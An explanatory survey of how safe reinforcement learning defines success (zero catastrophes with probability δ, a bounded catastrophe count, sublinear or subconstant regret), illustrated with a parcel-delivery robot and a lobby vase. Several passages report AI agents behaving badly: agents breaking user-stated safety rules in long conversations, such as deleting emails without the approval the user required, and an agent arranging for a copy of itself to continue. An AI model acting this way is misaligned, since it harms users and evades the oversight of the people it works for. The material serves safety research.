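# No catastrophes, few catastrophes or low regret: success criteria for safe reinforcement learning

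## Interaction histories and the judge who decides what is a catastrophe

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, usually a program or a machine controlled by one, learns from the results of its actions. After each action the agent receives an observation and a number called the reward, and its task is to collect as much reward as it can. Safe reinforcement learning deals with agents whose mistakes can do serious harm, often while they are still learning. The field has no single definition of "safe". *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) reviews seven common ways of writing safety as a constraint on the agent's behaviour and mentions several more.

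The designer of an agent that starts out ignorant of its surroundings might require that the agent probably never cause a catastrophe, that it cause at most some fixed number of them, or that it lose little reward compared with a good policy. An agent can meet one of these criteria and fail the others. To compare them, we need a common notation, and we need to specify who decides what counts as a catastrophe.

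### A robot, a lobby and a vase

Suppose a robot delivers parcels in an office building. The quick route crosses the lobby, where there is an antique vase, and the slow route goes around the lobby by the service lift. The owner has a cupboard full of such vases and puts out another whenever one breaks. Each time step is one delivery. The robot's action is the route and speed it chooses, and its observation is what the camera and bump sensor record. Its reward is 1 for a parcel that arrives on time, 0.8 for a late one, and 0 if a vase breaks on the way.

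The interaction history is the full record of actions, observations and rewards up to some time. A policy is a rule that gives the next action, possibly at random, from the history so far. An environment is a rule that gives the next observation and reward from the history and the latest action. The robot does not initially know which environment it is in. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) uses this notation. A policy and an environment together determine the probability of every possible history. This probability is the product, over all steps, of the chance that the policy picks the recorded action and the chance that the environment then returns the recorded observation and reward. Every probability P below is of this kind.

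A policy takes the whole history as input, so the notation doesn't need a separate term for learning. A robot that tries every speed in its first hundred deliveries and then settles on the best one follows a single policy throughout, and anything it breaks in those deliveries counts against that policy.

Much of the literature assumes a simpler environment called a Markov decision process (MDP), in which the next state and reward depend only on the present state and action. The lobby is an MDP if the robot can see everything that matters, such as its own position and whether the floor is wet. If each knock loosens the plinth a little and no sensor registers it, the robot's present observation is not enough, because earlier knocks also matter. Even in an MDP, it can be a mistake to label single states or actions as safe. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (2012) gives an example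 in which a safe policy and an unsafe policy use the same action in the same state. The policies differ in how often the agent passes through that state, so safety in this example is a property of policies. This is one reason to show a judge the whole history rather than a single state and action.

The horizon is the number of steps over which someone judges the agent. Some agents work in episodes of fixed length, and the environment resets after each one. The history of an episode is called a transcript. Other agents run once, either for a planned number of steps T or with no planned end.

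A trap is a state from which the agent can never recover the value it has lost. A fall down the stairwell that wrecks the robot is a trap, but a broken vase is not, because it can be replaced. Papers differ on whether a catastrophe has to be permanent. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) uses the word for any irreparable harm, which includes the broken vase if one cares about that particular vase. A mentor, which some papers call an "advisor", is a person or trusted policy that the agent can ask to choose or show an action.

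### Christiano's judge

In *Learning with catastrophes* (2016, reposted 2019), AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano defines a catastrophe as an event so bad that we would not accept it even once, such as a self-driving car speeding up to 65 mph in a residential area and hitting a pedestrian. He leaves it to an outside judge to decide what counts as a catastrophe.

In this model the agent works in episodes, each of which yields a transcript and a reward between 0 and 1. The judge (Christiano's word is "oracle") reads a transcript and says whether it is catastrophic, as a quality-assurance analyst might. The judge can assess any sequence of observations and actions, including sequences that never happened. A trainer can therefore show the judge invented transcripts, such as ones in which the robot smashes a vase, before deploying the robot. Christiano describes a procedure that searches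 for such transcripts and trains the agent on them. The judge is unavailable after deployment because nobody has time to review each action before the robot takes it. If a real episode then produces a catastrophic transcript, the agent has failed, regardless of what it does later.

The two measures of performance are the probability of such a failure and the total reward if no failure occurs. The benchmark for reward is the best policy, within some class, that never makes a catastrophic decision, so the robot need not match the reward of a policy that races through the lobby and sometimes hits the plinth. Christiano also gives a batch version, in which the agent first has many training episodes where catastrophes carry no penalty, and both measures cover only what happens afterwards. For the robot, these episodes would take place in a practice lobby with plastic vases.

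Christiano says the judge should count a transcript as catastrophic only if the agent made a catastrophically bad decision and its observations were plausible, meaning that we have a right to expect the agent to handle them. The plausibility condition matters because the judge also reads invented transcripts. For example, someone could make up a camera feed in which the lobby turns upside down between two frames, and it would be unreasonable to fail the robot for what it did next.

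Another assumption is that the problem has some policy whose transcript is never catastrophic, no matter what nature does. Without such a policy, the agent would have nothing to learn.

For a weak system, the judge may be a human. A more powerful system might take catastrophic actions that look harmless to a human, so Christiano wants the judge to be a team of humans and AI systems that is more competent than the agent being trained. The definitions that follow take the judge's verdict as given and don't address how far a real judge falls short of this standard or how its errors affect a guarantee.

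### Shah's objection

The assumption that some policy is never catastrophic is fairly strong, as Rohin Shah pointed out in a comment on the post. Suppose the judge looks only at the observations, and the environment can be any computable process. Take some sequence of observations that the judge would call catastrophic, such as footage of a vase in pieces on the lobby floor. Some computable environment produces exactly that footage whatever the robot does. Every policy is certain to fail in that environment, so no policy is safe in all environments, and the problem has no solution. Shah wrote that to make the problem solvable, one must either limit what the environment can do or have the judge consider the agent's actions as well as the observations.

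Much experimental work limits the environment. *Trial without Error* (2017) used Atari games and defined certain outcomes as catastrophic: letting the paddle go close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting one's own barriers in Space Invaders, and dying on Level 1 in Road Runner. Judging by outcome makes sense there because the games are fixed and a player can affect what happens. Some of these catastrophes are also "locally avoidable", meaning that changing course just beforehand prevents them, so a human overseer with no skill at the game can still recognise the danger and supply an action that averts it. If the paddle in Pong slid to the bottom by itself, no policy could avoid catastrophe, as Shah's argument implies.

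Another commenter, rmoehn, replied that Christiano's judge already sees both observations and actions, and that the two conditions on a catastrophic transcript refer to the agent's decision. Shah answered that this was clear from the post, but that the question was what a judge would have to be like in practice. If the judge condemns only actions that would knowably lead to something bad, the agent learns to avoid foreseeable catastrophes, whereas the post had seemed to rule out all catastrophes.

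The reply is right about the text, but Shah's point still holds. A judge can see the actions and still ignore them or use them badly. For example, a judge might blame the robot for every accident because it took the route where the accident happened. The other route would always have been blameless, yet no policy is safe, because some environment produces an accident on whichever route the robot takes. Christiano's assumption requires a single policy that stays blameless against every sequence of observations, and that policy has to choose each action before the later observations arrive. A judge who blames with hindsight breaks this assumption. The judge has to go by what the agent could have known when it acted, which is roughly the property Shah thought the post should have flagged. In the end rmoehn agreed.

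Another reason to want this, besides solvability, is to keep the agent focused on its actual job. As rmoehn noted, an agent that must prevent every catastrophe, whatever its origin, has an incentive to put great resources into foreseeing and preventing them at the expense of that job. A delivery robot, for example, might reinforce the building against earthquakes when it should be making deliveries.

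Whether something counts as a catastrophe therefore depends on what the agent decided rather than on what happened. If an earthquake topples and breaks the vase while the robot waits at the lift, the judge finds no catastrophe. If the robot races across a wet floor and clips the plinth, but the vase only wobbles, the judge could count the near miss as a catastrophe or not, because Christiano's conditions specify only when a judge must not find one. The number of catastrophes need not equal the number of broken vases, so readers of a guarantee about "catastrophes" need to check which of the two it limits.

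Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, build the same shift into their formal definitions. They define an event as a set of finite histories that each end in an action. The event happens at step t if the agent's action at that step completes a history in the set. Whether it happens can therefore depend on the action and everything the agent has seen by then, but not on the environment's response to that action.

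### Events that nobody has written down

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives a more general definition, which doesn't involve a judge. An event is a set of infinite interaction histories (any set that can be assigned a probability), and it happens if the history that unfolds belongs to the set. "The robot breaks a vase at some point" is an event, and so is "the robot breaks only finitely many vases".

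Their main concern is the event that the agent gets destroyed, but they decline to define destruction because each simple definition has gaps. If it meant that all future rewards are 0, for example, an agent might count as destroyed even though it had arranged for a copy of itself to carry on elsewhere. Their theorem holds for every event, so it holds for the right definition of destruction, whatever that is, provided that a corresponding set of histories exists.

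A footnote shows that the agent's destruction can be defined as an event, meaning a set of infinite histories. The definition models a particular person at a computer terminal as a probability distribution over replies to a given text. The person is shown the history so far and asked whether the agent looks destroyed. The event contains every infinite history in which the probability of the reply "yes" exceeds 0.9 at some time. Nobody could list these histories, but the set is well defined. Christiano's analyst can be defined mathematically in the same way, so that "catastrophe" means whatever the analyst would call a catastrophe on reading the record.

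A proof that every agent of some kind runs into trouble can cover all events, so it doesn't have to specify which one is the catastrophe. But a designer who wants an agent to avoid the catastrophe has to ask the judge or assume something about the event. Cohen and Hutter, for instance, give a guarantee for events that no designer knows how to describe, but they assume that a computer could recognise the event within certain limits of time and memory.

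A catastrophe must also be recognisable from a finite history, because that is all a judge reads. If the rule is that the robot must eventually return every key it borrows, no finite history can prove a violation, since the robot may still return the key tomorrow. A judge can only count violations of what computer scientists call a "safety property". *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) uses the formulation that every infinite history violating such a property has a finite "bad prefix", an opening stretch after which no continuation can satisfy the requirement. "Never break a vase" is a safety property because nothing that happens after a vase breaks can undo the violation.

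### The catastrophe count and the three criteria

Once a history contains a catastrophe, so does every longer history that begins with it. To avoid counting the same catastrophe at every later step, the judge marks a history only when its last step completes a new one. Ebtekar and Cohen handle repeated events this way. They say an event occurs for the nth time at a history if the history has the relevant property and exactly n of its prefixes, including itself, have it. The catastrophe count N_T is the number of marks up to time T, and N is the number over the agent's whole run, which may be infinite. In Christiano's episodic setting, the judge gives one verdict per transcript, so N is the number of catastrophic episodes.

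Regret compares the agent with a reference policy, such as the best policy for the true environment or the mentor's policy. The regret R_T is the reference policy's expected total reward over T steps minus the agent's.

Each success criterion applies to every environment in a stated class, because the agent does not know which of them it is in.

| Criterion | Statement | Length of run |
|---|---|---|
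| Zero-catastrophe | P(N ≥ 1) ≤ δ | One episode, a fixed horizon or an unbounded run; δ means something different for each |
| Bounded-catastrophe | N ≤ B | An unbounded run, with B the same however long it lasts |
| Sublinear regret | R_T / T → 0 as T grows | Ever longer horizons, or one unbounded run read off at each T |
| Subconstant regret | R_T → 0 as T grows | A fixed horizon that the designer knows in advance |

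Requiring zero catastrophes over a single episode is close to what Wachi and colleagues call a joint chance constraint, which caps the probability that the agent enters any unsafe state during the episode. The cap does not carry over to longer runs. If each episode independently has a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe, a thousand episodes have a 63% chance of at least one. For an unbounded run, δ has to cover the agent's total risk over the whole run. Because the joint constraint is hard to handle directly, some methods bound the expected number of visits to unsafe states, E[N], which is never smaller than the probability of at least one visit, P(N ≥ 1).

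A "zero violation" guarantee sometimes limits only the expected cost, so catastrophes can still happen. *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) requires that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the agent's policy has an expected cost no higher than a threshold in all K episodes. If each broken vase has a cost of one and the threshold is 0.01, a robot can meet this requirement for a thousand episodes and still break about ten vases.

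**A bounded number.** This criterion only constrains long runs, since N cannot exceed H in a run of H steps with at most one catastrophe per step. Learning theory has guarantees of a similar form. In *Unifying PAC and Regret*, Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill (2017) count the episodes in which an agent's policy falls short of the best possible return by more than ε. A standard PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantee caps this count, with probability at least 1 − δ, at a number that depends on the size of the problem but not on how many episodes the agent plays. Replacing "falls short by more than ε" with "the judge finds a catastrophe" gives a version of the bounded-catastrophe criterion that may fail with probability at most δ. Setting B = 0 in this version gives the zero-catastrophe criterion.

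Liu and colleagues also have a bounded version, but theirs sums the amounts by which expected cost exceeds the threshold and lets episodes below the threshold offset episodes above it. A catastrophe count allows no such offsetting, because later safe episodes do not undo a catastrophe.

The definition of regret does not include the judge, so a catastrophe matters only as much as the reward the agent loses because of it. Regret can be sublinear even if the total loss grows without limit, as long as the average loss per step goes to zero. For example, a total loss of √T is 100 after 10,000 steps and 1,000 after a million.

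Subconstant regret is a stranger idea, since losses an agent has already suffered do not usually shrink as it continues. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) explains that total regret goes to zero as a function of the horizon T, not of the time step t. The designer fixes T first and sets the algorithm's parameters to suit. Subconstant regret therefore means that agents built for longer runs lose less in total than agents built for shorter ones.

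Plaut and colleagues bring catastrophe back into regret by defining the payoff at each step as the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened yet. The product of the payoffs is the probability of avoiding catastrophe for the whole run, and regret is the mentor's product minus the agent's. If the mentor never causes a catastrophe, regret equals the agent's probability of causing one.

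Definitions of regret also differ in where the reference policy starts. In R_T, it starts at the beginning and builds its own history. Ebtekar and Cohen instead compare, at each step, what the agent can expect from then on with what a mentor could expect if it took over from the same history. The two definitions may differ only slightly in a building without traps. But if the robot is lying at the bottom of the stairwell, a mentor who takes over there will do no better, so the second kind of regret stops growing, while R_T increases with every parcel the robot fails to deliver.

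A robot can meet one of these criteria and fail another, as three robots in the same building show. Suppose the reference policy crosses the lobby slowly, earns 1 per delivery and never breaks anything, and the judge holds a robot responsible for each vase it breaks. The first robot always takes the lift. It has N = 0, but it loses 0.2 on each delivery, or 2,000 over 10,000 deliveries, so its regret is linear. The second breaks a vase on each of its first three deliveries and copies the reference policy from then on. It fails the zero-catastrophe criterion, meets the bounded one with B = 3, and has a total regret of 3. The third breaks a vase on each delivery whose number is a perfect square (1, 4, 9, 16 and so on) and otherwise copies the reference policy. After 10,000 deliveries it has broken 100 vases and lost 100 units of reward, an average of 0.01 per delivery and falling. Its regret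 is sublinear, but it keeps breaking vases for as long as it runs, so it eventually exceeds any fixed B.

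## The case for no catastrophe at all, with high probability

Supporters of the zero-catastrophe criterion argue that if a catastrophe is something we would not accept even once, as Christiano has it, then it makes little sense to ask how many an agent may cause. The agent also can't make up for a catastrophe by performing well later. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* gives the example of a self-driving car that crashes and then drives superbly.

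Most of learning theory assumes the opposite, that an agent can recover from every error. Such an agent can try every behaviour and keep whatever works, because a bad start matters less as the run goes on. Plaut and colleagues object to using this approach for surgical robots or autonomous weapons.

*A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction for AI agents that use software tools on a person's behalf. An agent that leaves a task half done can usually try again, and success at other tasks may offset the failure. If it deletes emails without the approval the user required, the user may be unable to recover them, and good work elsewhere does little to compensate.

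The argument is strongest for harms that would leave nobody able to fix the agent. Engineers normally adjust a misbehaving system until it works. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) point out in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* that this approach does not work for a failure that threatens humanity's existence.

### Why the criterion leaves room for δ

Even if one catastrophe is too many, the criterion has to let the agent cause one with probability δ, because certainty is impossible. Michael Cohen explained why in a short post, *Value Learning is only Asymptotically Safe* (2019).

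He, Vellambi and Hutter had just proved a safety result about an agent on a computer in a sealed room with an operator. The episode ends before the door opens. The agent tries to maximise reward for the current episode only, so it has nothing to gain from influencing the world outside, but it has to learn this. Under certain assumptions, and with suitable settings, the agent's model of the world becomes benign at some episode and stays so forever, with a probability as close to 1 as one likes. Benign means roughly that, in the model, the agent cannot raise its reward through the outside world.

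The theorem guarantees safety only in the limit. It doesn't bound how long the agent takes to become safe or cover the episodes before then, so it allows any finite number of catastrophes early on. Cohen wanted an agent that is safe for its entire lifetime, but thought this would be very hard to prove for any agent.

He supposes that someone has built an agent that correctly learns from evidence what people, on reflection, want. Such an agent can presumably learn almost any human preferences, so some sequence of observations would convince it that everyone is better off dead. Cosmic rays sometimes flip bits in a computer's memory, and there is a tiny chance that they will flip exactly the bits needed to turn the agent's real record into that sequence. Therefore, nobody can guarantee with probability 1 that even this agent will be safe for its whole life.

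Cohen wrote that he was willing to accept this risk. He wanted to know what designers should aim for if certainty is unattainable and safety in the limit isn't enough. Hardware faults are one reason for a δ. Another is that a learner has to judge its environment from a finite sample, which can be misleading. For example, the delivery robot might by chance see only dry floors in its first hundred deliveries.

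One commenter objected that an event can be possible and still have probability zero, such as getting exactly 1 when you pick a number uniformly between 0 and 1. That doesn't apply to a computer's memory, which has finitely many bits. If each bit has some independent chance of flipping, every pattern of flips has a positive probability, however small. The commenter added that the universe will run down before cosmic rays have had very long to act. But Cohen meant only that the fatal pattern has a positive probability, not that it will eventually turn up. Readers could take his original sentence either way, and he edited it.

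The same commenter argued more convincingly that the more data an agent has, the more false data it should take to change its mind. This helps explain why Cohen still expected the agent to be safe in the limit. Over a long run, the share of flipped bits settles near the very small probability that any one bit flips, and a competent learner should be able to cope with that much noise. If the number of flips needed to mislead the agent grows in proportion to its age, the probability of that many flips falls exponentially, so most of the lifetime risk comes early.

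Another commenter thought the title was too strong, since Cohen had only pointed out that nobody yet had concrete results for value learning except in the limit. This commenter expected a PAC-type bound to be possible, at least in MDPs, under which the agent is nearly optimal by time T with a probability that rises with T. Such a bound would be an improvement, because the designer would know roughly how long the dangerous period lasts. But it wouldn't make that period safe, since an agent that is nearly optimal by step 10,000 could still have caused a catastrophe at step 5.

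Participants in the thread also disagreed about how often errors are irreversible. One suggested assuming that an agent following some baseline policy could always get back to the best course within a certain time. Another replied that getting back is usually impossible in the real world. The first answered that most reasonable-looking actions have no important irreversible consequences. A supporter of the zero-catastrophe criterion can accept either view. If irreparable harm is rare, the judge will have little to mark, but an agent that doesn't know which actions are dangerous may still need to be careful with all of them.

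The most direct answer to Cohen's question pointed to delegative reinforcement learning, in which the agent can hand a decision to an advisor. If the advisor never falls into a trap and has some chance of choosing the best action, the agent's regret over the whole run is bounded. Cohen's own later answer also relies on help. Cohen and Hutter proved that an agent with a mentor can, with probability at least 1 − δ, avoid ever being the first to cause a given event. The designer can make δ arbitrarily small by making the agent more pessimistic. If the mentor never causes the event either, this result meets the zero-catastrophe criterion for an unbounded run.

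### The arithmetic of a long run

A small δ for a whole run is a much stricter demand than a small risk at each step. Let ε_t be the probability that the agent causes a catastrophe at step t, given that it has caused none before. Its chance of getting through T steps without one is the product of payoffs that Plaut and colleagues use:

(1 − ε_1) × (1 − ε_2) × … × (1 − ε_T).

The steps don't have to be independent, because each risk is conditional on the steps before it.

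Suppose the robot has a one-in-a-million risk of catastrophe on every delivery. Its chance of making a million deliveries without one is (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000, which is about 1/e, or 37%. For ten million deliveries, the chance is about 0.005%. However small a constant risk is, the chance of avoiding catastrophe goes to zero as the number of deliveries grows. Cohen and colleagues use this fact in the last step of their proof about curious agents.

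Risks per task can be far higher than one in a million. Shen and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-5.5 tasks in which the user had stated a safety rule early on and a long, harmless conversation had followed. In 12.4% of runs, the model completed the task but broke the rule. An agent that faced this risk afresh on every task would have a 27% chance of getting through ten of them. (The 12.4% is an average over different tasks, so this is only an illustration.)

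An agent that learns ought to become safer over time, but a risk that goes to zero isn't necessarily enough. Suppose the risk at step t is 1/(t+1), so that it is a half at the first step, then a third, then a quarter. The chance of surviving T steps is

1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × T/(T+1) = 1/(T+1),

because everything else cancels. The agent has a 1% chance of surviving 99 steps, and in an unbounded run it is certain to cause a catastrophe in the end. By the millionth step its risk is as low as the robot's, but it has almost certainly caused a catastrophe long before then.

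Since 1 − x is never more than e^(−x), the chance of survival is at most e^(−S), where S is the sum of the risks so far. If S grows without limit, as it does for 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …, the chance of survival goes to zero. Shen and colleagues prove this more generally, for any agent whose risk, as long as it has been safe, never falls below the terms of a sequence with an infinite sum. Making violations rarer may therefore only postpone one, so they also have a program check each proposed action against fixed rules before it takes effect.

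The sum has to be small as well as finite, since risks that add up to 2 leave at most a 14% chance of survival. Conversely, the probability of at least one catastrophe is never more than the sum of the risks. An agent whose risks add up to at most δ therefore meets the zero-catastrophe criterion for an unbounded run. One schedule that achieves this is

ε_t = δ / (t(t+1)).

Because 1/(t(t+1)) equals 1/t − 1/(t+1), the first T risks add up to δ × (1 − 1/(T+1)), which approaches δ but never exceeds it. With δ = 1%, the robot may take a risk of 0.5% on its first delivery, about 0.009% on its tenth and one in a hundred million on its thousandth. The risks of all later deliveries can add up to only about a thousandth of δ.

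| Risk at step t | Sum over a million steps | Chance of no catastrophe in a million steps | Chance in an unbounded run |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 1 | 37% | 0 |
| 1/(t+1) | 13.4 | 0.0001% | 0 |
| One in a hundred million | 0.01 | 99% | 0 |
| 0.01/(t(t+1)) | Just under 0.01 | 99% | 99% |

*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) builds a budget like this into a learning algorithm. The algorithm has one policy that pursues reward and a backup policy that tries only to stay safe. Before each action, it estimates the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state if the agent takes the proposed action and follows the backup policy from then on. If the estimate is below that step's limit, ε_t, the agent goes ahead; otherwise the backup policy chooses the action. The limits may add up to no more than the total risk the designer allows. For an episode of T steps, Goodall and Belardinelli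 suggest dividing the total equally among the steps, and for an infinite run they use a series with a finite sum. The guarantee depends on the estimates being right, which is easy to ensure only if the algorithm already knows how the environment works.

### Fixed, unbounded and planned horizons

The meaning of "probably never causes a catastrophe" depends on the horizon. In the weakest version, the designer picks a fixed horizon of T steps, and the probability of a catastrophe within those steps is at most δ. A risk of δ/T per step is enough to meet this bound, but the guarantee does not cover any step after T.

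Guarantees for a fixed horizon often get weaker as the horizon gets longer. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, shows that a learner's policies stay within a small margin of a safety limit for K updates with probability at least 1 − Kδ. If δ is 0.1%, this lower bound is 90% for a hundred updates, but for a thousand it is 0% and guarantees nothing.

A guarantee for an unbounded run can come from a schedule of shrinking risks or from bringing the system to a region where the risk is zero. *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions* (2026) uses the second method. With probability at least (1 − ε)^K, the system reaches a target region within K steps without entering an unsafe state. Once inside, it never leaves, so the guarantee extends to all later times.

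Plaut and colleagues want the total risk of catastrophe to vanish as the planned horizon T grows, which is what subconstant regret means if the mentor never causes a catastrophe. The risk per step therefore has to shrink faster than 1/T. If it is exactly 1/T, the chance of surviving all T steps is (1 − 1/T)^T, which tends to 1/e, or about 37%. In an example from their paper, the risk per step is L/(2T), where L is a constant, and the chance of survival tends to e^(−L/2), or about 61% if L is 1.

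A risk that vanishes as the horizon T grows doesn't guarantee safety in an unbounded run. A different agent may be built for each T, and the one built for a million steps might cause a catastrophe at step 1,000,001. A lifetime risk of 1% doesn't imply a vanishing risk, since the total risk may be close to 1% at every long horizon. But if the designer can choose the lifetime risk δ, as with Cohen and Hutter's agent, setting it to 1/T for a planned run of T steps makes the risk vanish as T grows.

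### The agent that does nothing

The main objection to the criterion is that a useless agent may meet it. A robot that never leaves its charging bay breaks no vases, however long it runs and however small δ is. Designers who care only about the number of catastrophes have no reason to prefer a robot that delivers parcels.

Tests of real systems show a related problem. Shen and colleagues measure how often a model does a task safely when the safety rule is in the current request but breaks the rule when it appears only earlier in the conversation. The small model Llama-3.1-8B failed in this way less often than GPT-5.5, at 8.5% against 11.5%. But when the rule was far back in the conversation, Llama completed only 3.5% of the tasks safely, against 76.3% for GPT-5.5, and it completed tasks in violation of the rule about twice as often. Its rate on the first measure was low because it seldom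 did the task safely even when the rule was in the current request.

Supporters of the criterion reply that safety should be paired with a separate measure of reward. Christiano's benchmark for reward is the best policy that never makes a catastrophic decision. The idle robot falls far short of this benchmark, since the robot that always takes the lift also breaks nothing and still earns most of the reward. Goodall and Belardinelli combine the two measures by maximising expected reward subject to a probability of at least 1 − ε of never being unsafe. Alongside their safety theorem, Cohen and Hutter prove that their agent's expected future reward eventually at least matches what the mentor could expect from the same position. In all three approaches, extra reward cannot make up for failing the safety requirement.

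This reply assumes that some policy is both safe and useful. If every useful action carries a little risk, as the cosmic-ray argument suggests, the best zero-risk policy may be to do nothing, or no zero-risk policy may exist. Christiano avoids this problem by having the judge condemn bad decisions rather than bad luck. Goodall and Belardinelli avoid it by allowing a total risk of ε, but then the designer has to decide how much risk the agent's usefulness is worth. That looks like the kind of trade supporters of the criterion wanted to rule out. Supporters can answer that the designer makes the trade once, before the agent starts, and that the agent never weighs a catastrophe against its own reward.

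Doing nothing is also not always safe. A surgical robot that stops halfway through an operation may kill the patient. An agent that has to be safe in many environments can't rely on inaction in all of them. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* contains a stronger result. An agent can avoid catastrophe in one particular environment and still earn very little, but under the paper's assumptions, any algorithm guaranteed to avoid catastrophe in general also earns high reward in MDPs with traps. The algorithm needs a mentor, because no learner can meet the zero-catastrophe criterion in an unknown environment without prior knowledge or outside help.

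## The case for a bounded number of catastrophes

An agent that starts out ignorant and has nobody to ask may have no way to learn that an action is dangerous except by taking it. Supporters of the bounded-catastrophe criterion accept this and ask that the agent cause at most B catastrophes, however long it runs. With B = 10, the delivery robot averages at most one catastrophe per hundred deliveries over a thousand deliveries, and at most one per hundred thousand over a million.

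A falling average doesn't give this assurance, since the robot that broke a vase on every perfect-square delivery had a falling average but would never stop breaking vases. For this reason, Ho, Le and colleagues (2021), in *Online Robust Control of Nonlinear Systems with Large Uncertainty*, call a finite limit on mistakes a stricter requirement than sublinear regret. Researchers have also proved finite limits for problems in which nobody can promise zero mistakes. The best-known proofs concern prediction.

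### Ten mistakes among 1,024 hypotheses

*Learning Quickly When Irrelevant Attributes Abound* (Littlestone, 1988) studies a learner that, in each trial, receives an example, predicts which of two answers is right, and then finds out whether it was correct. One fixed rule determines all the right answers, and the learner has a list of hypotheses that includes this rule. A mistake bound is a limit on the learner's total mistakes that does not depend on the number of trials and holds whichever hypothesis is true and whatever sequence of examples appears, even if an adversary picks them.

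Suppose the owner has the robot move vases between rooms. Heavy vases slip out of a gentle grip and light ones crack in a firm grip, so the robot should switch grips at some cut-off weight. The robot knows only that the cut-off is one of 1,024 values. If it uses the wrong grip, the vase breaks and the robot learns that the other grip was right. The judge counts each broken vase as a catastrophe.

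The halving algorithm, which Littlestone traces to several earlier authors, keeps a list of all the hypotheses that fit what has happened so far. When a vase arrives, each cut-off on the list recommends a grip, and the robot follows the majority. If the vase breaks, the majority was wrong and the robot strikes out at least half of the list. One mistake leaves at most 512 cut-offs, a second leaves at most 256, and the tenth leaves one. The robot never strikes out the true cut-off, so the one left must be the true one, and the robot makes no eleventh mistake. In general, the algorithm makes at most log₂ N mistakes when it starts with N hypotheses.

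No deterministic learner can guarantee fewer than ten mistakes with these cut-offs. An adversary can always present a vase from the middle of the remaining range and declare whichever grip the robot uses wrong. Each time, half of the remaining cut-offs are still consistent with the adversary's answers, so this can happen ten times.

For other sets of hypotheses, the logarithm is far too high. Suppose the owner has 1,024 vases and exactly one of them needs the firm grip. There are again 1,024 hypotheses, but the robot makes at most one mistake if it uses the gentle grip until a vase breaks, because it then knows which vase needed the firm grip.

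The exact worst-case number of mistakes is the Littlestone dimension. The adversary's strategy forms a tree, with an example at each branching point and one branch for each answer. Whatever the learner predicts, the adversary declares it wrong and follows the other branch. Every path through the tree must agree with some hypothesis, since one of them is assumed to be true. The dimension is the depth of the deepest complete tree of this kind. Littlestone proved that an adversary can force this many mistakes on any deterministic learner and that a variant of the halving algorithm never makes more. The variant predicts the answer whose remaining hypotheses have the deeper tree, instead of the answer with more hypotheses, so each mistake lowers the remaining depth by at least one.

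In *How many mistakes does it take to learn an interval?*, Daga and Ramu (2026) calculate the dimension exactly for a harder version of the robot's problem, in which only vases within some range of weights need the firm grip. Their formula gives 18 mistakes for 1,023 possible weights and 20 for 2,047. The obvious method is to wait for a vase inside the range and then search for each end separately. For about half of the possible numbers of weights below 100,000, an adversary can force this method to make one more mistake than necessary.

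The dimension can also be infinite. If the cut-off may be any real number between 0 and 1, the adversary can keep splitting the remaining range forever, so no finite B exists. Adding a privacy requirement can have a similar effect. *Differential privacy* requires that a learner's output reveal very little about any single example. *Private online learning and prediction for Littlestone classes* (2026) proves that, under this requirement, the number of mistakes must grow with the length of the run for every hypothesis set whose dimension is finite and at least two.

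In *Ambiguous Online Learning*, Kosoy (2025) lets the learner give several answers at once. The learner makes a mistake if none of the answers is right or if the true hypothesis rules any of them out. Depending on the hypotheses, the best possible bound on mistakes over T rounds is roughly constant, roughly √T or roughly T. Only the constant bound meets the bounded-catastrophe criterion.

### Limited exposure to dangerous actions

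Littlestone's learner finds out the right answer after every trial, but an agent that chooses actions often doesn't. If the robot takes the lift, it doesn't learn whether the lobby would have been safe. *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) proves finite bounds for such agents. After each action, the agent receives a damage signal, which is 1 if something unsafe happened and 0 otherwise.

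They begin with a set of options, each with its own fixed probability of causing damage. For the robot, these might be ten routes through the building. If the owner tolerates no risk, the algorithm tries routes at random and drops a route for good the first time it causes damage. It never drops a perfectly safe route, and each unsafe route breaks at most one vase. The number of broken vases therefore can't exceed the number of unsafe routes.

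Castellano and colleagues bound a different quantity, exposure, which is the number of times the agent chooses an unsafe option, whether or not damage follows. If a route breaks a vase with probability μ per delivery, the first breakage takes 1/μ deliveries on that route on average, so the expected exposure is at most the sum of 1/μ over the unsafe routes. Suppose three routes are unsafe and break a vase on one delivery in 2, one in 10 and one in 100. The expected exposure is at most 2 + 10 + 100 = 112, even though the robot breaks at most three vases. Most of the exposure comes from the least dangerous route, because it takes the most deliveries to break a vase. If the robot picks evenly among the remaining routes, their argument bounds the expected time to find all three unsafe routes at about 1,600 deliveries.

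These bounds are possible because it is easier to find out which options are dangerous than which is best. One broken vase is enough to prove that a route isn't perfectly safe, while proving that one good route is better than another takes more than one delivery. *Learning to be safe, in finite time* (2020) contrasts detecting unsafe options with searching for the most rewarding one, where an agent has to keep trying inferior options and the number of such trials grows with the logarithm of time.

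The task gets harder if the owner accepts routes with a risk of, say, up to 10%. A single breakage no longer shows that a route is too risky, so the algorithm runs a statistical test on each route and drops it when the evidence of excessive risk is strong enough. If the designer requires less evidence, the robot drops unsafe routes sooner but also discards more safe ones. Simulations with 1,000 options showed the same trade-off.

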